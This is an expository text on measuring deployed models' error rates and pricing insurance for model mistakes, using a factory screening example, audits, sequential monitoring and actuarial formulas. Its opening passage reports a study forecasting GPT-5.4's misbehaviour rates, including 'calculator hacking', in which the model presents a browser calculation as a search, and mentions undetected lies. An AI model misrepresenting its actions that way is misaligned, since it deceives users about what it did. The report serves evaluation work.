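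According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

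The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but an insurer wouldn't know beforehand which categories those would be.

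The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering might therefore improve the forecasts a good deal, although this was one model that replaced a fairly similar one.

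The GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't pure advance predictions either, because the researchers changed their method after the model's release. They then fixed the forecasts before looking at the later rates. The same judge produced the forecasts and the later rates, so the study shows only how well the simulation predicts the judge's flag rate. If the judge misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the later rate exactly while both are far too low.

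Agents are harder to simulate, because a single run may depend on hundreds of calls to other software. OpenAI tried replacing that software with a language model that had access to records of past calls and to the code repository as it stood at the time. Another model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. Simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the records and repository, they passed 11.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to its real ones, but matching those is easier than forecasting a new agent's rates.

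An insurer would have trouble repeating this work because, as OpenAI notes, outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations. When WildChat, a public collection of chats, was used instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The main study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments and use through OpenAI's programming interface, so its results provide little evidence about the business customers most likely to want insurance.

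## What labelled observations from operation establish

An operator who can get the correct answers for even a few hundred deployment cases no longer has to guess what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the factory picks 200 parts at random from those the screening model has handled since deployment, and inspectors examine each one closely. They find the model was wrong about 54, or 27%.

### A random audit

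For an audit of *n* cases with a share $\hat e$ wrong, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval of about 21% to 34%. This rules out the 15% that followed from assuming label shift, the 39% from the smeared lens and the 44.1% from the new supplier's marked parts. The covariate-shift estimate of 27.2% is well inside the interval.

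The audit requires only that every deployed part had the same chance of selection and that the inspectors labelled the selected parts correctly. It works even if the model is badly calibrated, and it works for any kind of shift. It also hardly matters whether the 200 parts were drawn from ten thousand or ten million.

But the result doesn't prove covariate shift. Suppose that 35% of parts are now faulty, that the model still catches 90% of them, and that new lighting has raised its false-alarm rate to 36%. The flag rate is then 55% and the error about 27%, the same as under covariate shift. However, about 8% of unflagged parts would be faulty, compared with 3% under covariate shift. Of the 200 audited parts, about 90 would be unflagged. If inspectors found three faults among those, the interval for the share of unflagged parts that are faulty would run from about 1% to 9%, which includes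 both figures. An insurer can price the total number of mistakes without knowing the cause, but needs to know the cause to judge whether the rate will last.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. Estimating an error rate near 27% to within one percentage point would take about 7,600 labels.

### Showing that mistakes are rare

Many models that people want to insure should be wrong far less often than the screening model. If a model's error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* random cases is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *e* at which that chance falls to 5%:

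$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 correct answers in a row show that the error is below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Any mistake raises the number:

| Mistakes found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to show an error below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

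The operator has to choose a row in advance. An operator who plans 3,000 checks, finds a mistake and then extends the total to 4,700 gives the model a second chance to pass. A model with an error of exactly 0.1% would then pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Good models often fail this test too. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting 3,000 cases right in a row. Even at 0.01%, the chance is 74%. At error rates this low, the inspectors' mistakes also matter. If they mislabel 0.5% of parts, a perfect model will appear to have a 0.5% error rate, and more checks by the same inspectors won't lower it.

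The benchmark for driverless cars in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least this safe. This follows from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by the benchmark rate is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

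Susan Paddock, a co-author of the RAND study, noted in 2016 that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and said that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Ten million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit 27 times the benchmark.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Fortune's figures of 2.29 million injuries in 2013 and 3 trillion miles a year give a rate of 76 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than that. A car that injured people half as often as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of driving that far without an injury. An insurer can therefore learn about frequent, small claims long before it learns about rare, large ones.

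Testing cannot show that a system meets the most demanding reliability requirements. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that these requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they traced the 1993 paper to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system and 340 years for a thousand running side by side.

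Another way to see the difficulty is to ask what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that someone starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *s* hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running the next 1,000 without failure. It would need 99,000 failure-free hours to have a 99% chance. Someone with good engineering reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the operating record.

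### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The factory has 200 labelled parts and thousands of unlabelled ones. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both. Someone first predicts the correct answer for every case by any convenient method, then uses the labelled cases to measure how far the predictions are off on average and corrects for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it for many kinds of estimate, and for an error rate it is simple. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model was wrong about labelled case *i* and 0 if it was right, and let *g* be the prediction of *Z*. With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled cases,

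$$\hat R_{\text{PP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Z_i-g_i)$$

The first term is the predicted error rate on the unlabelled cases, and the second is the correction. The 95% interval is

$$\hat R_{\text{PP}}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g-Z}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ stands for a variance. If the predictions are usually right, *g* − *Z* is usually zero, its variance is small, and the interval is narrow.

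Suppose the factory has a slower second model that marks each of the screening model's answers as probably right or probably wrong.

1. In the audit, it marks 43 of the 54 wrong answers as wrong, and 15 of the 146 right ones. That is 58 marks, or 29%, when the true figure is 27%.
2. On 20,000 parts that nobody has audited, it marks 31%.
3. The corrected estimate is 31% + (27% − 29%), or 29%.
4. The interval runs from 24% to 34%. This is about as precise as an audit of 300 parts without the second model.

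Poor predictions can make the interval wider than the audit alone would give, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. If the second model tossed a coin for each part, the margin would be 9.3 points either side instead of 6.2. The remedy is to multiply every *g* in the formula by a weight λ, which is close to 0 for useless predictions and rises towards 1 for good ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The best value is

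$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,g)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

In the example, λ is 0.66, the estimate becomes 28.3%, and the margin falls to 4.5 points, which is the margin that about 370 labels would give on their own, rather than 200.

The same method helps estimate the share of bad notes among those the factory's language model writes to suppliers. Counting the bad notes among 200 graded by people gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and using those grades only to correct a language-model judge gives 2.3. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ gives 1.5.

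Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific questions for which they had plenty of labels and could hide most of them. They compared how many labels each approach needed to reach a statistically significant conclusion:

| Question | Labels alone | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How common are spiral galaxies? | 449 | 189 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 35 | 21 |
| How strongly do certain yeast genes express? | 900 | 764 |
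| Analysis of health insurance | 6,653 | 5,569 |

The saving was 58% for the galaxies but only 16% for health insurance. Treating the predictions as correct, with no labels to check them, gave intervals that missed the true value in every case.

Using a model as a judge may save fewer human labels when grading the newest language models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is likely to be the case when the model being graded is better than all earlier ones. The savings they found in practice were even smaller.

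Prediction-powered inference requires no assumptions about the predictions, but its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population. A January audit may not correct predictions for June, because the second model's error rates, like those of a language-model judge, can change between the two.

### Choosing which cases to label

A random audit uses many labels on easy cases. Under covariate shift, 47.1% of the screening model's flags are wrong but only 3.0% of its other answers, so inspectors learn more from checking flagged parts. If they check 160 flagged parts and 40 unflagged ones, they should find about 76 mistakes, or 38%. This is far too high as an estimate of the overall error rate because flagged parts are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting the error rates of the flagged and unflagged groups by their real shares, 55% and 45%, gives 27.2%.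 The standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for 200 parts chosen at random.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, generalise this to cases chosen one at a time. At each step, every unlabelled case has some probability *q* of being next, and a case that was likely to be chosen counts for less. With *M* labels from a pool of *N* cases, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\,(r_m-1)$$

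where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the *m*-th case labelled. To get $r_m$, take the chance that this case would have had in a purely random choice among the cases still unlabelled, and divide it by the chance *q* that it actually had. In a large pool $v_m$ is close to $1/(Nq)$, so a case with twice the usual chance of selection gets half the usual weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case that could involve a loss has some chance of selection.

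The best choice of *q* is proportional to the expected loss on each case. Nobody knows the expected loss before labelling, so Kossen and colleagues estimate it with a second model, called a surrogate, which they ideally retrain as labels come in. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that for language models the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need retraining, so the method takes much less computation.

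An operator could save more effort by using the tested model's own confidence to choose which parts to label, but Kossen and colleagues generally advise against it because the surrogate can then never disagree with the model. For example, the screening model is 97% confident about each of the new supplier's marked parts and wrong about all of them. If inspectors chose parts in proportion to the model's uncertainty, assumed to be 18% for all other parts, only about 14 of 200 labels would go to marked parts, compared with 64 in a random audit. Each of those 14 would carry a large weight. The estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 8 points instead of 3.5, so random selection is safer for anyone who suspects confident mistakes.

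### Misses that nobody sees

Few operators audit at random. Most businesses get labels as a by-product of their work, and that work depends on the model's output. The factory's inspectors would normally examine only flagged parts, because their job is to find faults among those, and the unflagged parts would go straight to customers.

Suppose that of every 1,000 parts the model flags 550, and inspectors find that 259 of those are sound. They know nothing about the other 450. The same inspection records fit all of these situations:

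| Unflagged parts that are faulty | Missed faults per 1,000 parts | Share of all faults caught | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14 | 96% | 27.2% |
| 10% | 45 | 87% | 30.4% |
| 30% | 135 | 68% | 39.4% |

An insurer that covers the cost of faulty parts reaching customers cares mostly about the second column, where the highest figure is about ten times the lowest. Inspecting another 10,000 flagged parts wouldn't narrow that range. But if inspectors checked 300 unflagged parts at random and found no faults, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of unflagged parts that are faulty below 1%, or fewer than five missed faults per 1,000 parts.

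A lender has the opposite problem. It learns which approved borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random share of rejected applicants, though some of them would default.

Acting on a model's answer can also change the label. If a clinician treats a patient early because of a sepsis alert, and sepsis never develops, the record shows a false alarm even though the alert may have saved the patient's life. Random selection doesn't solve this, because the outcome without treatment is missing for every treated patient. Human reviewers may cause a milder version of the problem. An inspector who sees that the model flagged a part may be more likely to call it faulty, so the factory should hide the flag during an audit.

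### Late labels and changing models

Missed faults often come to light eventually, when a part breaks or a customer complains. Early records therefore undercount the model's mistakes, because those that take longest to appear are not yet in them.

In the last row of the table, the model raises 259 false alarms and misses 135 faults per 1,000 parts. Inspectors find the false alarms within a day. If only a tenth of the missed faults come to light within a month, the factory then knows of about 272 mistakes, an apparent error of 27.2%. The true error is 39.4%, but the apparent error happens to match the covariate-shift estimate exactly, so the operator might take it as confirmation. The usual remedy is to count only parts old enough for nearly all their faults to have appeared, but the error rate is then out of date by the length of that wait.

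An average over time can also hide a change. The 54 mistakes in the audit might have been 18 among the first hundred parts and 36 among the second hundred, after the lighting changed. The average of 27% would then describe neither period. The second hundred would be the better guide to next month's error rate, but it gives a much wider interval, from about 27% to 46%.

The model may change as well. If a vendor updates the screening software after 3,000 correct cases, those cases are evidence about the old version. They count towards the new version only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike, for instance by running both on the same labelled parts. Inspectors who have seen many false alarms may also start approving flagged parts without checking them properly, so more faulty parts reach customers even though the model's error rate stays the same.

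### Checking every week

Since the error can change, an operator will want to keep auditing and raise an alarm if it gets too high. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable because their false-alarm rate holds only for a single look at the data. If the factory tests a fresh sample every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. If it tests the accumulated data each week instead, that chance grows more slowly but still exceeds 5%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates this with an ordinary test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate. The test kept to 10% when used once but quickly exceeded it when used continuously.

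*Sequential tests* stay valid however often the operator looks. One kind works like a series of bets. Start with $1 and bet against the claim that the model's error is at most 20%. After each randomly chosen part, multiply the money by 1.35 if the model was wrong and by 0.9125 if it was right. At an error of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

$$0.2\times1.35+0.8\times0.9125=1$$

so the game is fair, and at any lower error it loses money on average. Someone playing a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. If the factory raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%.

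After 54 mistakes in 200 parts, the bettor would have about $17, just short of an alarm. The ordinary interval for the same audit, 21% to 34%, already excludes 20%. That difference is the price of being free to look after every part. With stakes suited to the true error, the average number of labelled parts before an alarm is roughly:

| True error | Labelled parts needed |
|---|---|
| 22% | 2,500 |
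| 27.2% | 200 |
| 36% | 45 |

A smaller rise in error takes longer to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for its own method.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare deployment with validation instead of using a fixed limit like 20%:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the source error from the validation data.
2. Add a tolerance, such as five percentage points, for increases too small to matter.
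3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower limit on the deployment error that is valid at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the total from step 2.

The number of labelled parts needed to detect a rise in error depends heavily on the tolerance and the size of the validation set. If allowing for sampling error raises the screening model's error estimate from 18% to 21%, and the factory tolerates another five points, the alarm level is 26%. Detecting a true error of 27.2%, only 1.2 points above that level, would take around 8,000 labelled parts.

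The method raises an alarm for harmful shifts but not for harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and gave it distorted ones. Moving the digits sideways or up and down, which people would hardly notice, was consistently harmful, while blurring them or adding a zigzag line was not. An alarm based only on how different the inputs looked would have been a poor guide to which distortions were harmful. In the factory, such an alarm would go off when the flag rate rose to 55%, even if the cause was a label shift that had lowered the error.

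The method allows labels to arrive late and the error to drift, but when the error drifts, it tests the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the screening model errs on 18% of the first 1,000 labelled parts and on 36% after that, its average error doesn't pass 25% until about 640 parts later. Starting a new test at every step solves this but makes some false alarms inevitable. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, false alarms come at least 1,000 steps apart on average.

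Predictions on unlabelled data can shorten the wait for an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the sequential method with prediction-powered inference. In its main image test, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled photographs, and the noise in them gradually increased. The true average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only labelled data raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised none during the test.

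A second test used a language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. Using a stronger language model as the predictor brought the alarm forward to about step 450. These gains are modest, and the test allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25%. A stricter limit on false alarms would have delayed all the alarms.

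### How insurers monitor their own models

Insurers already have this problem with the models they use to price ordinary policies. Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025), in *Model Monitoring*, distinguish two reasons a motor insurer's model might go out of date. The portfolio mix may change, for example if the insurer attracts more young drivers, while drivers of each kind have accidents as often as before. They call this virtual drift, and it corresponds to covariate shift. Or drivers of the same kind may start having accidents more often, which is concept shift.

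They test only for concept shift, and tell users to compare samples with a similar mix of policies so that a change of mix doesn't distort the result. The procedure has two parts:

1. Check whether the model still ranks policies correctly by risk. The measure is the Gini score, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. If the score on new claims is far outside its normal range of variation, the model needs rebuilding.
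2. If the ranking holds, check whether the predicted claim rates are still right, first overall and then for each price group. If only the overall level is off, the insurer can scale every prediction and keep the model.

They tested it on 67,801 French motor policies with simulated claims, so that they knew exactly what had changed. In one set of simulations, the claim rate rose with age for drivers over 30. The p-value is the probability of a change in the score at least this large if nothing had really changed:

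| Rise in claims at age 60 | Gini score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.268 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.255 | 0.02 |

When they instead raised every driver's claim rate by 10%, the ranking test detected no change, as it should, because the drivers were still in the same order. The second part of the procedure detected the rise and correctly identified it as a change in the overall level.

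Even with nearly 68,000 policies, the ranking test gave only weak evidence of a 15% rise at age 60. Brauer and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a false alarm rate of perhaps 32% instead of the usual 5%, since an unnecessary review costs less than leaving a bad model in use. They also found that a change in record-keeping can look like drift. Splitting some policies' records into shorter periods lowered the Gini score from 0.289 to 0.277, although the model and the claims were the same.

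Testing for concept shift alone would not be enough for an insurer of the screening model. Under covariate shift, the model's error rises from 18% to 27.2% purely because the mix of parts has changed. Comparing samples with the same mix would correctly show no concept shift, but the insurer would still have to pay for about 50% more mistakes. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that a change of mix can harm a model that is weak on the kinds of policy that become more common, but their analysis assumes that the training data were rich enough to avoid this.

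Their timetable also shows how old the evidence can be when an insurer uses it. In 2024 the insurer builds a model from claims made between 2020 and 2023, and uses it to set prices for 2025. During 2025 the insurer decides whether to keep the model for 2026, and the latest full year of claims it can check is 2024. When the 2026 policies begin, the newest of those claims are a year old.

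## From an error rate to an insurance premium

To cover the screening model's mistakes for a year, an insurer needs to estimate how many parts the model will screen, how often it will be wrong and what a mistake costs. Multiplying the three gives the expected claims, or *pure premium*. Singh and Orfanoudaki (2023), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, a presentation of joint work with the reinsurer Munich Re, use the same arithmetic:

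$$\text{pure premium}=\text{number of uses}\times\text{probability of an error}\times\text{average loss per error}$$

Suppose the factory screens 100,000 parts a year and each mistake costs €50:

| What has changed since validation | Error | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | €900,000 |
| Label shift | 15% | €750,000 |
| Covariate shift | 27.2% | €1,360,000 |
| A smeared lens | 39% | €1,950,000 |
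| A new supplier's marked parts | 44.1% | €2,205,000 |

The last four rows all fit a flag rate of 55%, so without labels the insurer can't tell whether to expect claims of €750,000 or almost three times that.

### What an error costs

Label shift can be more expensive than covariate shift, despite its lower error rate, if missed faults cost much more than false alarms. At €200 for a missed fault and €20 for a false alarm, the pure premium would be €1.2 million under label shift and about €790,000 under covariate shift.

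Many mistakes never lead to a claim, either. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, a paper with the same title as the presentation, work through the example of a model that reads 50,000 screening mammograms a year. At the alert threshold they recommend, they expect it to miss 131 cancers and raise 7,682 false alarms. They assume that 2% of missed cancers and 0.1% of false alarms end in a paid claim:

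| | Errors | Paid claims | Cost per claim | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 131 | 2.6 | $250,000 | $655,000 |
| False alarms | 7,682 | 7.7 | $15,000 | $115,000 |

These costs do not include the adjustments for severe cases. Missed cancers are under 2% of the errors but account for 85% of the expected claims in the table. The assumed claim rates and costs are based on ordinary malpractice cases because mammography algorithms have no litigation history. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that data are missing on both the frequency and the severity of AI losses.

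### Expenses and bad years

The pure premium leaves nothing for expenses, profit or years with more claims than expected. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki add these as follows, where *C* is the insurer's total payment for the year:

$$\Pi=(1+\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[C]+r\,\big(\text{CVaR}[C]-\mathbb{E}[C]\big)$$

The loading μ, set at 15%, covers administration and profit. CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) is the average payment in the worst 5% of outcomes. The insurer has to hold capital to survive those outcomes, and *r*, set at 6%, is the yearly cost of that capital.

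Suppose the insurer somehow knew that the screening model's error was exactly 18%. The number of mistakes would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100{,}000\times0.18\times0.82}\approx121$$

That is about €6,100. In the worst 5% of years, claims would average about €12,500 more than expected, and 6% of that is €750. The premium would be €1,035,000 for expected claims and expenses, plus €750 for bad years.

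### Uncertainty about the rate itself

In practice, the insurer doesn't know the rate. Suppose that true error rates differ between deployments with a standard deviation of eight percentage points around 18%. If *p* is the unknown rate and *n* the number of parts, the variance of the number of mistakes *N* is

$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=n\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+n^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The first term is chance and the second is uncertainty about the rate. Because the second grows with the square of *n*, it soon dominates:

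| Parts screened | Standard deviation from chance alone | Standard deviation from the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 121 | 8,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,215 | 800,000 |

Screening more parts averages out the luck of individual parts, but every part has the same unknown error rate.

For 100,000 parts, the standard deviation of claims is now €400,000. If the rates follow a bell curve, claims in the worst 5% of cases average €1.73 million. The charge for bad years rises from €750 to about €49,500, which adds less than 5% to the premium. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also give a more conservative formula, (1 + μ) × CVaR, which applies the full loading to the average claims in the worst 5% of cases. Under that formula, the premium rises from €1.05 million to €1.98 million. The first formula is reasonable if the insurer has good evidence for the average of 18% and the spread of eight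 points. If the average is actually 27.2%, the first formula's premium of €1.08 million doesn't cover the claims in an ordinary year.

An insurer can reduce its exposure by capping its payments. A yearly limit of €1.3 million would lower the expected payment only from €900,000 to about €867,000, but it would lower the average payment in the worst 5% of years from €1.73 million to €1.3 million. The factory would bear any losses above the limit.

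Insuring many factories also helps, as long as their error rates are unrelated. With 100 such factories, the standard deviation of the average rate falls from 8 points to 0.8. But if their deviations have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they share a supplier, the standard deviation falls only to 4.1, and adding more factories never brings it below 4. Factories that run the same software are especially likely to have related errors. Munich Re's *aiSure* warns that AI systematically repeats a mistake until someone finds and corrects it.

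### Weighing a customer's own record

After the factory's audit found 54 mistakes in 200 parts, the insurer has two figures to choose between: 27% from the audit and 18% from validation. Motor insurers have the same problem. In an example from the Society of Actuaries, a driver's own record suggests an accident frequency of 0.60, but the average for similar drivers is 0.20. The best forecast is probably somewhere in between. *Credibility weighting* calculates it as

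$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own record}+(1-Z)\times\text{group average}$$

In the version named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, the weight *Z* is

$$Z=\frac{n}{n+K},\qquad K=\frac{\text{expected process variance}}{\text{variance of hypothetical means}}$$

where *n* is the number of observations. Both variances are standard actuarial terms, which *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* also uses. The process variance measures how much one customer's results vary by chance. For a single part it is *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over customers. The variance of hypothetical means measures how much the true rates differ between customers.

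With a spread of eight points between deployments, *K* is 0.141/0.0064, or about 22. The audit's weight is then 200/222, or 0.90, and the estimate is 0.90 × 27% + 0.10 × 18%, or 26.1%. With a spread of only two points, *K* is 0.147/0.0004, or about 368. The weight falls to 0.35 and the estimate to 21.2%. Some other weights are:

| Parts audited | Weight with an 8-point spread | Weight with a 2-point spread |
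|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

If deployments usually have similar error rates, an audit result of 27% is more likely to be partly bad luck. The same audit therefore gives a pure premium of about €1.31 million if error rates vary widely between deployments and €1.06 million if they vary little.

The audit also reduces the uncertainty, multiplying the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-Z}$, which takes it from eight points to about 2.5. Under the more conservative premium formula, the audit lowers the price from €1.98 million to €1.80 million, even though it raises the estimated error from 18% to 26.1%. Under the cheaper formula, the price rises from €1.08 million to €1.52 million.

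Using the validation error of 18% as the group average favors the factory, because the average error across deployments may well be higher. If that average were 23%, the estimate with the narrow spread would be about 24% instead of 21.2%.

The insurer can't learn the spread from the factory's own audit, however large it is. Suppose that inspectors audit 200 parts at each of five factories and find error rates of 14%, 18%, 23%, 29% and 36%. A study note from the Society of Actuaries covers calculations of this kind:

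1. The average is 24%, and the variance of the five results is 76.5 squared percentage points.
2. Some of that is chance. With 200 parts each, chance accounts for about 8.8.
3. The remaining 67.7 is the estimated variance between factories. Its square root, 8.2 points, is the spread.

Five factories give only a rough estimate of how much the true rates vary between factories. If the true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the spread runs from about 4 to 25 points. Narrowing that interval substantially would require more factories. Auditing 20,000 parts at each of the five would remove nearly all of the chance variation in step 2 but would hardly narrow the interval.

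### Insuring a promise

Much of the insurance now sold for model errors backs a performance guarantee, which pays only if the model does worse than an agreed level. Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, describes this in the slides *Insuring AI* as insuring errors above expectation.

Suppose the vendor of the screening model guarantees an error of at most 20%, and the insurer pays €50 for every mistake beyond that. Write *m* for the expected error rate, σ for the standard deviation of the true rate around it, and *t* for the guaranteed level. If the rate follows a bell curve, the expected payment is

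$$n\times\text{€}50\times\sigma\,\big[\varphi(d)-d\,(1-\Phi(d))\big],\qquad d=\frac{t-m}{\sigma}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. With an expected error of 18%, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the rate | Chance of a payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Almost 0% | Almost €0 |
| 2 points | 16% | €8,300 |
| 4 points | 31% | €40,000 |
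| 8 points | 40% | €115,000 |

The pure premium for covering every mistake would be €900,000 in all four rows, but the price of the guarantee depends almost entirely on how unsure the insurer is about the error rate. The price is also sensitive to errors in the assumed average rate. If deployments average 23% instead of 18%, with a spread of eight points, the expected payment more than doubles, to about €246,000.

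In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic launched a cover of this kind with Munich Re. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the cover offers AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, and that Mosaic underwrites it. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes its triggers as automatic and "parametric-style". Parametric insurance pays when a measured quantity, such as wind speed, crosses a preset level.

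The vendor's guarantee sets the level, so it differs between policies. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's Dennis Bertram gives examples such as a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, Mosaic requires past predictions and their actual outcomes so it can judge whether the guarantee is realistic.

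A payment trigger based on measured performance can misfire if the measurement uses few cases. Suppose a quality-control model catches 96% of defects, as its vendor promised, and the contract pays if the measured rate falls below 95%. In a test on 100 defective parts, the model has a 21% chance of missing six or more, which would trigger a payment. With 2,000 defective parts, the chance of a payment is only about 1%. The measurement also fails if the factory inspects only flagged parts, because it never finds the defects the model missed and so measures a detection rate of 100%.

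### How Munich Re says it sets a price

Munich Re has sold insurance for model performance since 2018, when it covered a fraud-detection model. The account below comes from Munich Re itself and includes no premiums or claims results to check it against.

According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessment has two steps. The insurer first reviews how the customer built the model and looks for problems such as unrepresentative training data, data drift or poor monitoring. It then estimates the chance of underperformance from historical performance data. The model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium.

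According to Prosiegel's slides, the data review includes stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases. This is a sensible way to look for the spread that matters so much in the calculations above. If the screening model's monthly error had stayed between 16% and 20% for two years, an insurer could reasonably expect small changes in similar conditions. But if no new supplier had appeared in that time, the record would provide little information about how one would affect the error. Prosiegel names both covariate shift and concept drift as risks but gives no formula for pricing either.

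For generative models, which produce text or images, Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* sets out several conditions for covering false or harmful output:

- The assessment covers a single specified task, because a model can be good at one and poor at another.
- The developer limits what users can put in, for example by restricting the topics of their questions.
- The contract defines exactly what counts as a false or harmful answer.
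- The tests use a representative sample of inputs, or continuous testing with human feedback where such a sample is unavailable.

For the factory's language model, the insured task might be writing notes to suppliers about faulty parts, and an error might be a note with the wrong batch number. The insurer could count these errors, but the policy wouldn't cover other kinds of bad notes.

Many generative products run on another company's foundation model, which that company can change at any time. Munich Re requires closer monitoring of these products, and it may pause the cover, change the guaranteed level or raise the fee if performance gets worse or seems likely to.

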